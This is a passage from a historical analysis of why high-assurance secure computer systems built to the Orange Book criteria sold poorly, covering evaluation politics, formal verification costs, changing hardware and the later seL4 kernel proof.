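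Bell, who had moved to Trusted Information Systems, answered the next year in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*. He wrote that the model was an abstraction of the kind physicists use, like Newton's account of the planets, and that nobody had offered it as a complete definition of security. It explicitly covered three properties, the two rules and the owners' permissions. A designer who disliked System Z could add tranquility, which had been in the first report of 1973. The theorem was valuable because it let designers check one change at a time, but it was never a justification of the model. Two definitions can disagree and both be sound, as when one textbook gives 2 as the greatest common divisor of 4 and 6 and another also allows −2.

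Bell also described a case in which somebody might want System Z's rule. Forward observers carrying a computer on their backs are about to be overrun, so the computer overwrites every sensitive file and then marks them all Unclassified. The designers intended this, though the model represents it as a mass downgrading.

Bell was right that McLean had found no error in the mathematics, and no manufacturer was going to build System Z. But Bell's example supports McLean's argument as much as his own. The observers' computer is safe because it destroys the data first, and Bell conceded that the model does not show the overwriting. A computer that skipped that step would look the same when checked against the rules. Customers for an A1 system were paying for proof that its design obeyed the model, and both sides now agreed that such a system could still be insecure in ways that mattered to its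 owner. The dispute is unlikely to have reduced sales by itself, since few buyers would have read it, but it supports the view that a single rule could not define security for every kind of work.

### Two minutes for a key

A customer who accepted all the inconvenience still did not get complete protection from leaks. In the Orange Book, the NCSC treated covert channels slower than about one bit per second as generally acceptable. The table shows how long a Trojan horse would need to leak various things at that speed and at a tenth of that speed.

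| What leaks | Bits | At 1 bit per second | At 1 bit every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact | 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| A 56-bit key, for the standard US cipher of the period | 56 | 56 seconds | 9 minutes 20 seconds |
| A 128-bit key | 128 | 2 minutes 8 seconds | 21 minutes 20 seconds |
| A page of 3,000 characters | 24,000 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 2 days 18 hours 40 minutes |

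The limit protects long documents fairly well but does almost nothing for encryption keys. Whoever has a key can read everything encrypted with it, so leaking a key for two minutes may reveal more than leaking a document for several days. Van Vleck thinks the only valid limit for such channels is zero, because a single bit could reveal whether a particular person had ever spoken to a grand jury.

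The figure had little scientific basis. Marvin Schaefer, who had worked on KVM/370, told Neumann that it came from Schell's head and that he and Daniel Edwards of the NSA did not accept it. Schaefer's team had demonstrated a channel fast enough to drive an IBM line printer at full speed, and he had been content with that at the time. Customers may have cared even less. One contributor to the same report had documented many covert channels in a secure file system, and the customer treated the list as a charming eccentricity.

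Two separate computers share nothing that could serve as a covert channel, so buyers with the most valuable secrets had both security and financial reasons to choose them over a security kernel.

### The worm of 1988

In November 1988 a self-copying program, or worm, spread between Unix computers on the Internet by exploiting flaws in network programs and guessing passwords. Bellovin reread the Orange Book, then the government's best advice on building secure systems, and concluded that nothing in it would have stopped the worm. Someone more senior told him that the book's B3 requirements would have, because they included a thorough search for bugs. Bellovin did not believe any search would find them all.

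He wrote this recollection more than 30 years later, but his reasoning can be checked against the rules. A worm that copies itself from one Unclassified computer to another reads and writes at a single level, so neither Bell–LaPadula rule blocks it. It could also spread upward, since the rules allow a program to write to a higher level. The search for flaws at B3 covered the trusted computing base, and a network program that worked at only one level could lie outside that base. Multics would probably have resisted one of the worm's methods, a buffer overflow, because of its hardware and programming language, but the Orange Book required neither.

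Bellovin says he understood the wider point only about a decade later. The model assumes a trusted kernel with untrusted programs above it, but most of the security problems he saw afterwards were in the programs, not the kernel. A company whose web server leaks customers' data has suffered a breach even if its kernel worked perfectly.

### The defenders' reply

Schell and Karger assumed a different attacker, a professional who plants hostile code in advance. They argued that only mandatory controls can stop such a Trojan horse. They thought detection would fail too, because a monitoring system would have only one odd event to notice before a careful attacker erased the evidence, as Karger and Schell had done on Multics. They also argued that their warnings had come true. By 2002 attackers were distributing fake software updates that contained Trojan horses, and programmers were hiding jokes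 in commercial products without their managers' approval, which showed how easily unauthorised code passed testing.

Part of this reply concerns assurance, not classification levels. Their trap door sat in the Multics supervisor, the code that would later enforce the labels, so no label would have stopped anyone who used it. The defence against that attack is a kernel small enough to check, built with a controlled compiler and delivered securely. Such a kernel could enforce rules other than the military model, and some later products kept the assurance without that model.

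The defenders are right that the mandatory rule counters a Trojan horse in an ordinary program. Nothing else in the Orange Book stops a hostile sorting program from copying a Secret file into an Unclassified one. But the rule blocks only transfers that violate the labels. It does not stop the program from destroying the user's files or passing them to someone at the same level, which is what a bank would fear. A trusted subject may also contain a Trojan horse, and users like those in Hawaii may confirm a transfer without looking at it.

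Separate computers enforce the same rule without a kernel. Karger conceded in 2005 that most classified systems in the Defense Department ran at a single high level, with every user cleared for everything on them. One problem he listed was that each machine needed its own copy of the less secret data, and the copies were hard to keep up to date. Another was that an analyst who learned from a spy's report that the enemy would attack at dawn had to warn the defenders at once without revealing the spy. Karger thought that people given isolated partitions on one computer would almost immediately want to move information between them, and would be very frustrated when they could not.

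His remedy was a shared file store where secret users could read lower-level files without copying them. To release a file to a lower level, the system would prevent anyone from altering it while trusted programs or human reviewers examined it, and would change its label only after the review. This is a better design than the one tested in Hawaii because the file released is exactly the one the reviewer approved. It still depends on trusted software and on an analyst who can recognise a clue to the spy's identity, so a buyer would have been able to share information faster but would have had no proof that it was the right information.

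## The third explanation: the government undercut its own market

Despite the faults of the military model, some defence organisations still had to handle several classifications at once. Bell and Schell held that this need was real but that purchasers settled for less secure systems. Stephen Walker, who designed the policy of evaluating commercial products, complained that NSA staff were killing technologies they should have promoted. By these accounts, the government broke its bargain with manufacturers. They were to build secure systems at their own expense, and the government was to evaluate the systems for free, publish the grades and ask for those grades in its contracts. Manufacturers who accepted found that the rules changed, evaluations took years, export controls blocked sales to some customers, and officials asked for high grades but then bought systems with low ones.

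### Walker's bargain

Nobody has established exactly why Walker gave up on paying contractors to build secure systems. Lipner found no mention of the change in Walker's oral history. Sheila Brand, the main author of the Orange Book, credits a 1977 workshop on auditing computer security, but the workshop's report does not explicitly recommend evaluating commercial products. The Department of Defense had a practical motive. Schaefer, who became chief scientist of the new evaluation centre in April 1982, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the department's specially built computers became steadily harder to maintain as manufacturers dropped the hardware and developers moved to other projects.

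Manufacturers disliked the new policy less than the old one because they no longer had to build to a government specification. Walker's Computer Security Initiative held public seminars for them from July 1979. It also sent teams of experts, under confidentiality agreements, to review products still in development.

The people drafting the criteria disagreed about how to grade products. Anne-Marie Claybrook of MITRE proposed that developers choose the requirements that suited each product's intended use. Schell objected that procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but could not judge between competing technical designs. He wanted a few ranked grades, so that an officer could work out the minimum grade for a job and pick a product from a published list. Schell won the argument, but his scheme would work only if manufacturers could predict the grade a product would get and procurement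 officers insisted on the grade each job required.

### A centre inside the NSA

Walker had worked at the NSA before he joined ARPA, and he did not want the NSA to run the new centre in its usual way. To protect government communications, the NSA decided what equipment was needed, gave companies detailed instructions and classified the work. Walker summed up its attitude to a contractor as "you'll do it only my way". He wanted manufacturers to put security into products that anyone could buy, and he thought the government would have to persuade them.

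According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the NSA got the centre anyway. Walker first suggested an office inside the agency with its own management, but the idea made no progress. Early in 1980 he began to circulate a plan for a centre at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian body, partly funded by the Department of Commerce. That August he explained it to the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman. Inman listened quietly until Walker mentioned Commerce, then pounded his desk and said he would go to the President to prevent it. He then offered to support Walker's earlier idea and agreed that the centre should not operate like the agency's communications security branch. Walker did not know that Inman had already settled this outcome in private with Walker's boss, Gerald Dineen.

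The NSA had good reasons for secrecy in its traditional work. An enemy who learns the key to a conventional code can read the messages, and even the general design of an encryption machine is useful to them. Computer security, by contrast, had been developed largely by academics, who needed to publish, and it aimed to prove that systems were secure. George Jelen, an NSA officer, reasoned that if a system could be proved impenetrable, there was nothing to gain by keeping its design secret. The agency had nevertheless hidden its role in the field. Researchers with NSA grants could not name their sponsor, and NSA staff at technical meetings could not normally say where they worked.

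The two traditions met in BLACKER, which combined encryption with access control. Its developers kept the system specifications unclassified, though for official use only, so that other specialists could review them. But they had to classify the device specifications as Secret or higher.

Secrecy was less of a problem at the centre than Walker had feared. The centre published its criteria, held open conferences and debated the criteria's meaning with manufacturers on its Multics forum. A veteran of the period, commenting on Faigin's *Musings on a Book of Orange* (2013), thought this openness was unprecedented for the NSA. But the centre gradually lost its independence. In 1985 the NSA merged its computer security and communications security work, and in 1990 it absorbed the centre's research and evaluation functions.

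The centre's position within the NSA also made it harder to reach civilian customers. It became "National" in 1985 partly to bring in other government departments and the banks. Civil liberties groups opposed a larger role for the NSA, and Congress forced the government to drop the most controversial parts of the plan. *Computer Security Policy Issues*, a RAND paper, describes an Act that gave the National Bureau of Standards a greater role in federal computer security. Putting the centre in the Bureau from the start would have avoided the dispute, but it would probably not have sold many A1 systems, because civilian departments and companies did not believe they faced the kind of enemy those systems were built to resist.

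### RACF and the missing examples

The first public draft of the criteria, in May 1982, named at least one real or planned system as a candidate for every class except the lowest and highest. Schell had insisted on these examples to keep the drafters realistic. A later draft dropped them, and Lipner writes that their absence "forced (or enabled)" evaluation teams to interpret the requirements without reference to real systems.

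IBM was among the first manufacturers to be surprised. The draft had named IBM's Resource Access Control Facility (RACF), an add-on that controlled access to files on IBM mainframes, as a model for C2. In 1984 RACF received a C1, the only one the centre ever awarded. Lipner recalls that people at the time blamed C2's requirement that a new file contain nothing left over from a deleted one, which IBM's engineers thought would slow the machine too much. Schaefer, who handed IBM the certificate, gives a different reason. RACF let customers turn off the log of who had opened which file, because some wanted the extra speed. He and the centre's director were more embarrassed than IBM's representative.

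In both accounts, the failure resulted from a choice IBM made for its customers' sake. Lipner adds that IBM could have foreseen the storage problem by reading the Orange Book. ACF2, a competing add-on for the same mainframes, included the control and received a C2 rating. RACF is therefore a poor example of unfair treatment, but it does show how little the drafters knew about the products they had chosen as models.

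Schaefer thinks KVM/370, which the 1982 draft listed as a candidate for A1, would have done even worse and received a D, the grade for failure. The Orange Book required a system to control and record what each individual user did. KVM/370's kernel could distinguish virtual machines but not the people sharing one. The evaluators wanted to allow only one person per virtual machine. Schaefer says the same of another A1 candidate of this type, which he does not name. Digital's VAX kernel had the same kind of design.

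### How the rules shifted

The people who wrote the Orange Book had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but most of the people who applied it had not. The centre hired many recent computer science graduates, and manufacturers complained that these recruits knew less about building systems than the developers they were judging. When the centre asked the authors what a phrase meant, they often disagreed.

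C2 required control over "named objects", with files and programs given as examples. Evaluators and manufacturers then argued over whether this included the channels that running programs use to pass messages between them, and whether operators in a locked machine room had to log in and leave a record like everyone else. In March 1988 a contributor to the forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

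The centre treated its answers to such questions as case law, which later evaluations had to follow. Each interpretation went through rounds of proposal, comment and revision that took weeks, months or sometimes years. Meanwhile, a manufacturer might have to settle a basic point of its design, but the evaluators could not safely advise it because the final ruling might contradict them. They were also wary of giving a company anything that looked like an official instruction. According to Schaefer, interpretations always seemed to add requirements, so products already under evaluation had to meet rules that had not existed when their makers applied. He and his colleagues called this "criteria creep".

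Documentation requirements grew in the same way. At C2 and B1 the Orange Book required little design documentation, mainly an outline of how the product protected itself and how its parts fitted together. By the mid-1980s evaluators wanted enough detail to understand the whole product. Commercial manufacturers often had no such documents or had let them go out of date, so they hired people to write them for the evaluators. Faigin, who is sympathetic to evaluation, concedes that documents written after a product is finished do nothing to make it more trustworthy.

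Some demands were hard to justify. A former employee of one manufacturer told Lipner about a system that used a separate computer only for administration. No user or untrusted program could reach that computer, but the evaluators still required it to isolate its trusted computing base, as if hostile programs were running on it.

The centre could have rewritten the unclear passages, but it was trying to make the Orange Book a mandatory defence standard. This took from August 1983 until December 1985 because the armed services and intelligence agencies all had objections. More than one agency wanted the criteria to be optional, arguing that nobody had confirmed a computer security threat. The centre's managers left the text alone because they feared that any change would reopen these arguments. Schaefer recalls having to defend criteria that he and his colleagues knew were flawed.

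### What an evaluation cost

The centre did not charge for evaluations, and Faigin describes the process as very expensive for the government, though neither he nor Schaefer gives a figure. Manufacturers had to supply documents and staff, and their products were delayed. The longest evaluation that these histories record is BLACKER's, which took five years, though BLACKER was a complicated system. According to Schaefer, some evaluations took so long that the hardware became obsolete and the manufacturer cancelled the product. He twice pressed the centre's senior managers to end a stalemate, once over an A1 product and once over a B2 product. In both cases the evaluators had no clear guidance on when they had checked enough.

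LOCK's development budget was roughly $4 million to $5 million a year. If a manufacturer had kept a fifth of a similar team through a five-year evaluation to answer questions and make changes, it would have spent a full year's budget, about as much as all of LOCK's added assurance work cost. Even a free evaluation could therefore have doubled the extra cost of high assurance.

By the time a rating arrived, the manufacturer was usually selling a later version of the product. The centre set up a programme to keep ratings current without repeating the whole evaluation, but only for the lower classes. During Schaefer's time there, its staff could not agree on how to do the same for B2 and above.

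### Officials who asked for A1 and bought something else

Schell's ordered grades were meant to make buying simple. The centre also published a method, based on work by Jelen, for calculating which grade a particular mix of secrets and users required. Schaefer describes one purchase for which the Air Force specified B2 "or equivalent". Multics was the only B2 product on the list, and no other manufacturer could have met the requirement in time, so the procurement officer rejected the specification as anticompetitive. Under this reasoning, the first manufacturer to reach a high grade could not benefit from it until a competitor caught up, and few competitors would try while the grade brought no sales.

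Other officials asked for more security than they needed. Many contracts specified an A1 product, and at least one asked for A2, a class the government had never introduced, so that the system would not go out of date. Often every user of the planned system would hold nearly all the necessary clearances, so B1 would have been enough. The centre's staff had to persuade these customers to ask for less. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote a participant who saw the same requirements "waived, watered down" once bidding began. A manufacturer that relied on the original requests would have badly overestimated its market.

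The centre also made little use of the products on its approved list. Schaefer and his colleagues could not persuade its director or most of its office chiefs to use any of them. The managers avoided even the centre's own B2-rated Multics, which the evaluators used every day.

### C2 by '92

In 1987 a government committee on telecommunications and information security ordered agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The NCSC promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner suggests the policy was a reaction to the small number of evaluated products, especially at the higher grades.

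The table divides the completed evaluations that he lists, repeat evaluations included, into two periods.

| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 56 |

The number of evaluations rose sharply, but C2's share fell from 60 to 36 per cent while B1's share rose. High-assurance evaluations also increased, but most of that increase came from projects that had started years earlier, such as BLACKER, and from new versions of existing products. The increase therefore may not contradict the idea that the policy drove out high-assurance systems.

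The policy succeeded partly because it required very little. Most large manufacturers were already having their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so an agency could comply by buying what it would have bought anyway. Faigin credits the policy with better protection in Windows NT, the ancestor of today's Windows, but Lipner doubts that anyone can tell whether manufacturers would have added this protection without it. The ratings could also cover less than they appeared to. In 1996, Windows NT's C2 rating applied only to a computer with no network connection and with its floppy disk drives disabled.

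Supporters of high assurance believed the policy did harm by showing manufacturers that the government had guaranteed a market for C2 but not for B2. But the order of events limits how much the policy can explain, because by 1987 SCOMP had already sold poorly and Honeywell had stopped developing Multics.

### Export controls and the proof tools

Manufacturers that reached B3 or A1 had trouble selling abroad. A participant in Digital's project told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the State Department's controls on such systems were "extremely onerous" and would probably have obstructed sales even to close NATO allies. The controls had a rationale, since secure computers would make foreign governments harder for American intelligence to spy on. The NSA was therefore encouraging companies to build products that its own intelligence gatherers had reason to keep from foreign buyers.

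With so few customers, losing some of them substantially raised the margin a company needed on each system. A company with costs like those of LOCK and its mail guard would have needed a margin of $160,000 per system to recover them if it sold 200 systems, compared with about $107,000 if it sold 300. Foreign governments also set up their own evaluation schemes, partly because the NCSC accepted only American manufacturers. An American company that wanted to sell in Europe might have to go through two evaluations.

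Export controls also covered the software that manufacturers needed for their proofs. The centre endorsed three tools for A1 proofs: Gypsy from the University of Texas, and one each from SRI and SDC. Developers then had to convert each endorsed tool to run on Multics, the system the centre used. This took a great deal of work at a time when users were moving to stand-alone machines. Walker complained that the conversions "burned up everybody's energy" without advancing the technology, and that the controls then restricted who could see the results.

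His complaint is fair with regard to the tools, but it can explain only a small part of the commercial failure. Manufacturers needed the tools only for A1. SDC's proof methods also improved considerably between AUTODIN II and BLACKER despite the restrictions.

### Whether better administration would have found buyers

Schaefer believes that slow, overcautious evaluations drove manufacturers away, mostly because the time and cost were unpredictable. He also thinks more A1 products might have appeared if the drafters had said which requirements mattered most. His account is credible because he is criticising his own organisation, and Secure Computing's decision not to risk an evaluation of LOCK fits it well.

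Faster evaluations, however, would only have given customers more products to choose from, and the products that passed, such as SCOMP, sold badly. Honeywell already held SCOMP's A1 certificate when it decided the grade was not worth pursuing again.

Customers were already reluctant to pay for secure systems before the centre existed. In the 1970s SDC sold a service in which its specialists broke into a client's computer, hoping the client would then pay to have the system rebuilt properly. According to Schaefer, many clients did not believe the findings until they watched someone take over their machine from a remote terminal. Even then they wanted a quick repair, and told SDC not to reveal the flaws that remained. Rebuilding an operating system cost more than any single client would pay, and customers put little pressure on manufacturers to do it.

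Later schemes changed much of what manufacturers had complained about. The United States moved evaluations to commercial laboratories, and the Common Criteria, an international standard that replaced the Orange Book, let manufacturers choose features and assurance separately. Demand for high assurance still did not appear. Faigin's explanation is that "people don't pay for invisible assurance". By the late 1990s, independent researchers were finding as many security problems in evaluated commercial products as in unevaluated ones. In 2014 the American scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost. Hardly any of the products concerned had been built to a standard like A1, so this conclusion is only weak evidence about A1.

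The government could have helped most as a buyer. It could have enforced its method for calculating the required class as firmly as it enforced C2, and overruled procurement officers who called B2 anticompetitive. That would have helped Honeywell and perhaps persuaded one or two competitors to stay. But the method required a high class only where people with different clearances shared a computer, so an office could avoid the requirement by buying a second computer.

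## The fourth explanation: computing changed faster than proof and evaluation

A second computer became much cheaper while manufacturers were building their kernels and waiting for ratings. Lipner told MacKenzie and Pottinger that by the time Digital had a time-sharing system ready for class A1, most customers had switched to workstations, powerful desktop computers for one user. According to this explanation, high-assurance systems failed because they took so long to finish that customers were by then buying a different kind of computer and facing different risks.

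MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Proof and evaluation made secure systems expensive and late, so purchasers chose cheaper, newer systems, and low sales then raised the price of each secure system. Slow evaluators caused part of the delay, but the programme's planners worried most about proof.

### Two to six lines a day

In 1980 Walker wrote that the spread of trusted systems depended more on progress in verification than on any other activity, and he made verification the main technology his initiative supported. In her draft criteria of 1979, Nibaldi had assumed that manufacturers would progress from proving their designs to proving their source code, and would eventually analyse the machine instructions that the compiler produced. She expected proofs of the hardware to come after the 1980s. By the mid-1990s manufacturers were still proving only designs, and no more often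 than ten years earlier.

The estimate of two to six verified lines a day, from fewer than 200 specialists, shows why proof fell behind computing. Young and McHugh published it in 1987, based on the Encrypted Packet Interface, a network security program that a team had verified with the Gypsy tools. The table applies that rate to other programs of the period, assuming 225 working days a year. The program sizes are not strictly comparable because some are counted in lines, some in instructions and some in statements.

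| Program | Size | Years of work for one specialist |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's demonstration kernel | About 1,000 instructions | 0.7 to 2.2 |
| Encrypted Packet Interface | Just over 4,000 lines | 3 to 9 |
| SCOMP's kernel | About 10,000 lines | 7 to 22 |
| Digital's VAX kernel | 48,785 statements | 36 to 108 |

Twenty specialists, at least a tenth of all those available, would have needed about two to five years to verify the code of Digital's kernel. Their pace would not have been unusual for careful work. A footnote in Neumann's report, drawing on Van Vleck's experience, gives NASA's output as only about three debugged lines per programmer per day. The shortage of trained people was probably a greater obstacle than how fast each of them worked.

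The big research projects of the 1970s show how much labour proof took. The Los Angeles team that was building a secure Unix put less effort into specifications than SRI did and more into verifying the lowest-level code. When it stopped, it had verified 35 to 40 per cent of the kernel, and its members claimed they could finish the rest if they had the resources. *seL4*, a 2009 paper by Klein, Andronick and colleagues on a much later kernel proof, is less hopeful. It reports that the Los Angeles team completed 90 per cent of its specification and 20 per cent of its proofs in five person-years. The 20 per cent and the 35 to 40 per cent may measure different things, since the first refers to the proofs and the second to the kernel. The team also had to simplify the kernel so much to make it provable that it ran about ten times slower.

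SRI's 400-page specification of PSOS was more thorough, but SRI completed only simple, illustrative proofs. Ford Aerospace had money for only trivial demonstrations that the code of KSOS matched its specification. According to Klein and colleagues, the first completed proof of a kernel's code was for KIT, an idealised system with 320 lines of artificial assembly instructions, which a researcher at the University of Texas verified in the late 1980s.

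SCOMP's A1 rating required much less. *Analysis of a kernel verification*, written while the evaluation was still under way, describes SCOMP as the first commercially available operating system with a formal verification. That verification took considerable hand analysis but covered only the design, so customers had no proof that SCOMP's 10,000 lines of Pascal did what the design specified.

Neumann remarked that vendors were three or four versions ahead by the end of an evaluation. This was also a problem for proofs, because a proof applies to one exact version. If the manufacturer changed the program, someone had to work out which parts of the proof still held, and with the tools of the 1980s that might mean repeating much of the work.

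All this explains why the government settled for design proofs, but it explains less about why products were late, because no manufacturer had to finish a code proof before selling its system. Digital had a working prototype in 1984, but full testing by outside customers began only in late 1989. The formal specification was still incomplete then, so the team cannot have held the kernel back to wait for it. The team spent most of those years writing the kernel, making it fast enough and reviewing it. On LOCK, formal work added about 22 per cent to the rest of the software effort, a large increase but not enough to delay a product by a whole generation of computers.

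### When separate machines became affordable

The financial case for a multilevel system came from the price of computers. Suppose an office works at L classifications and an ordinary computer costs p. The office can buy L separate computers, or it can save (L − 1)p by buying one multilevel computer that keeps the classifications apart. If developing the multilevel system costs F, customers as a group save money only if they buy more than F / ((L − 1)p) multilevel computers.

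As hardware became cheaper, sharing one secure computer between classifications saved less money, even though the threat and the rules had not changed. LOCK and its mail guard cost about $32 million to develop. A secure machine handling two classifications would have saved the price of one ordinary computer. At $200,000 per computer, 160 shared machines would have covered the development cost. At $20,000 it would have taken 1,600, and at $2,000, 16,000. These prices are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the secure machine runs as fast as an ordinary one.

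Cheap computers let an office keep uncleared people off its secret machines, but staff still had to copy information from one machine to another, a cost that the Anderson panel had listed.

Digital had chosen to use virtual machines, and personal computers also reduced interest in that technique, as Creasy, an engineer on IBM's early virtual machines, observed in the early 1980s. IBM and others had developed virtual machines largely to separate the users of a mainframe, and fewer people now shared one. *The Ideal Versus the Real* (Randal, 2019), a history of virtual machines and related methods, reports that companies including Digital, Honeywell and Intel brought out smaller computers in the 1970s without the hardware features that virtual machines needed. There was little activity in the field until the late 1990s.

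Sharing computers then became common again. In 1997 a Stanford University project called Disco revived virtual machines as a way to run ordinary operating systems on computers with many processors. Its team founded VMware, which released its first product in 1999. In 2003 researchers at Cambridge published another system, Xen, which included a way to bill each customer for their share of a machine. This work led to Amazon's cloud service, which opened for testing in 2006 and rents out virtual machines on shared computers. Digital's kernel did broadly the same job, but the company had cancelled it in 1990.

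The revival makes it hard to blame the failure on bad timing alone. Time-sharing had gone out of fashion by 1990, but cloud companies built a huge business on a new form of it. They let strangers share a computer, the open environment that Ware's task force had thought too dangerous, yet customers did not insist on a proven kernel and chose systems without high assurance. Randal writes that the companies involved generally understand the security risks and accept them because sharing is cheaper, more flexible and more reliable. She cites a study of the flaws reported in Xen and KVM, a rival system, between 2008 and 2012. In 80 per cent of Xen's flaws and 76 per cent of KVM's, the target was control of the software that separates the virtual machines or of the system hosting it.

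### Why volume favoured ordinary hardware

By the mid-1990s the Department of Defense had more than two million computers, 10,000 local networks and 100 long-distance networks, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. Honeywell had sold fewer than 30 SCOMPs. A company that sells so few machines cannot bring out faster processors as often as one that spreads the cost over hundreds of thousands, so it either keeps its old hardware or adapts its system to another company's.

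Adapting a secure system to new hardware takes work, but a system kept on old hardware becomes a worse purchase every year. Suppose the price of a given amount of computing halves every D years, and a secure system goes on sale T years after its designers chose its hardware. If the manufacturer still charges the original price and the kernel slows the machine by a factor of s, customers pay s × 2^(T/D) times as much per unit of useful work as they would on a new ordinary computer. The table uses s = 2, roughly the slowdown of Digital's kernel, and two assumed rates of price decline.

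| Delay before sale | Price halves every two years | Price halves every three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 times the ordinary price | 2 times |
| Two years | 4 times | 3.2 times |
| Five years | 11.3 times | 6.3 times |

A manufacturer could cut the price of old hardware, but it would then earn less on each of its few sales. The table also shows why a delay that would be tolerable for a bridge or a ship was so damaging for a computer. BLACKER's customer could wait five years for an evaluation because it needed that particular device and could not buy a faster one elsewhere.

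Private companies that tried to sell stronger protection in hardware had the same trouble. In 1975 Intel began designing the iAPX 432, a processor that controlled access through capabilities, protected tokens that each permit a program to use a particular object in particular ways. Randal reports that Intel meant it to be its next leading product. It shipped in 1981, late and far over budget. In tests the following year against three other processors, including Intel's own 8086, it was up to 95 times slower on some tasks. Intel had designed the 8086 in a hurry to protect its market share, and that chip began the x86 family of processors used in personal computers.

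The iAPX 432 also had a poor compiler, and Intel oversold it, so its failure does not prove that customers always choose speed over protection. The Plessey System 250, a British computer of the early 1970s that also used capabilities, succeeded commercially as a controller for telephone exchanges. Its customers bought a working exchange and did not have to compare its processor with others or find software for it. GEMSOS ran on mass-produced Intel processors but still sold poorly. Ordinary hardware reduced its price disadvantage but did not give customers a reason to want the kernel.

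Rapid change hurt ordinary manufacturers too. Lipner notes that many companies whose products passed C2 evaluations no longer existed when he wrote, because the market changed so radically in the 1990s. A C2 product cost much less to adapt than an A1 product, but that did not save its maker if customers stopped buying its type of computer.

### The risk moves to the network

People who used a separate computer for each classification level soon wanted to connect the computers. The Orange Book gave them little help. Schaefer recalls that its classes were explicitly for standalone computers, although many of its authors thought the principles would also guide the design of networks and databases.

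In a single computer, it is usually clear that a running program is a subject and a file is an object. BLACKER's designers could not always decide which parts of a network were subjects and which were objects, and had to return to first principles. The device also had to encrypt traffic, but its developers knew of no practical example of a formally specified encryption design, so they carried out the A1 proof only for access control. BLACKER became the second system to earn A1, six years after SCOMP, but the proof did not cover encryption, an important part of its security.

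Ricker (2026), who had worked in one of MITRE's computer security departments, remembers similar problems in *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, a message to a mailing list on the history of the Internet. The Strategic Air Command was installing secure local networks in Omaha on which every user would be cleared for all the information, and it badly needed a safe way to exchange information with other networks. MITRE's researchers were also trying to add security to databases, and they found that a guarantee about one layer of software did not carry over to the layer above. An operating system might protect a file perfectly while the database using it put the wrong classification on a single record. Ricker's group concluded that security would require both kernels and encryption.

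He also recalls that his department repeatedly failed to persuade MITRE's computer managers to protect the machines that outsiders could reach by telephone. Intruders then dialled into one of those machines, crossed to MITRE's main network host in Virginia, and went on to a government laboratory. These are one participant's memories several decades later, and they do not show that a security kernel would have failed. But the intruders used MITRE's computers mainly as a route to another site. As with the worm of 1988, the Bell–LaPadula rules would not have stopped them if they had stayed at one classification.

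Kernels were still useful once computers were networked, because a computer that connects networks of two classifications is itself a multilevel system. The mail guard, for example, needed the same strong separation as a time-sharing machine. The market for such computers was smaller, though, because an organisation needs only a few at the borders between its networks.

The hardware changed as well. According to Neumann, the Orange Book assumed that the hardware beneath the trusted computing base could not be compromised, and he thinks this assumption is no longer reasonable. Processors became far more complicated to run faster. They now carry out instructions before it is clear whether a program will need them, and in 2018 researchers showed that this can leak information between virtual machines. Randal writes that such flaws easily bypass software isolation. A kernel correctly proved secure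 on a 1980s processor might therefore be insecure on a modern one.

### The seL4 proof

For 30 years the unfinished proof at Los Angeles was good evidence that proof could not keep up with software. Then in 2009 Klein and colleagues in Australia published a proof of the code of seL4, a kernel of useful size. seL4 belongs to the L4 family of kernels, whose designers put as little as possible into the privileged part of the system. Device drivers, file systems and almost everything else run outside it as ordinary programs.

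The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification set out what each operation should do, an executable specification added the algorithms and data structures, and the C code implemented them. The team then proved that each lower level refines the one above, meaning that whenever the lower level takes a step, the level above can take a matching step, and the resulting states still correspond. The C program can therefore do only what the abstract specification allows. A property that holds in every execution of the specification, such as "this operation always finishes", also holds for the program.

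Most of the labour went into invariants, statements that must be true before and after every operation. One is that if an object in the kernel still refers to other objects, a capability for it exists somewhere in memory. A chain of such facts lets the kernel reuse memory after one quick comparison, instead of searching the whole system for anything that still needs the old object. The team proved more than 150 invariants, each for every operation the kernel could perform.

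The research group's own summary, published by Trustworthy Systems, gives the amount of work:

- The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof covers 7,500 lines of the C.
- The proof script is 200,000 lines long, about 3,500 printed pages.
- Design, programming, proof and the research on tools took about 25 person-years altogether.

Klein and colleagues report that about nine of the proof's 20 person-years went into general tools and libraries, and 11 into seL4 itself. At 225 working days a year, those 11 person-years produced about three verified lines a day. Klein and colleagues thought they could repeat the work on a similar kernel in six person-years, a rate of between five and six lines a day. Both rates are within the range Young and McHugh gave in 1987.

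The seL4 proof was much stronger, however. It covered everything the C code did, and a computer had checked every step. The seL4 team and its students had already found 16 defects in the code through use and testing, and the team found another 144 during the proof. The kernel was also fast. On one processor it passed a message between programs in 224 clock cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly code in a commercial L4 kernel, though the proof did not yet cover the code for that fast route.

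The team's records also help to answer Neumann's objection that software changes too fast to prove:

| Change to the kernel | Work to design and program it | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A call that combines several existing calls | One day | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permission to reply to a message | A small change, under 5 per cent of the code | About one person-year |

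A company could afford to repair a proof like this one if its kernel changed slowly. The second row suggests that effort grew roughly in line with size, because the change added 37 per cent to the executable design and took about 32 per cent of the time already spent on verification. If that held for much larger programs, proving Digital's 48,785 statements would take about 70 person-years at seL4's rate. But Heiser and Elphinstone, who had both worked on seL4, wrote in *L4 Microkernels* (2016) that even 9,000 lines had "pushed the limits" of what they could achieve.

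The proof also assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct. Later work extended it to the machine instructions, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct. But most systems built on L4 kernels also run at least one copy of Linux, and the proof covers the barrier around Linux but not the programs inside it.

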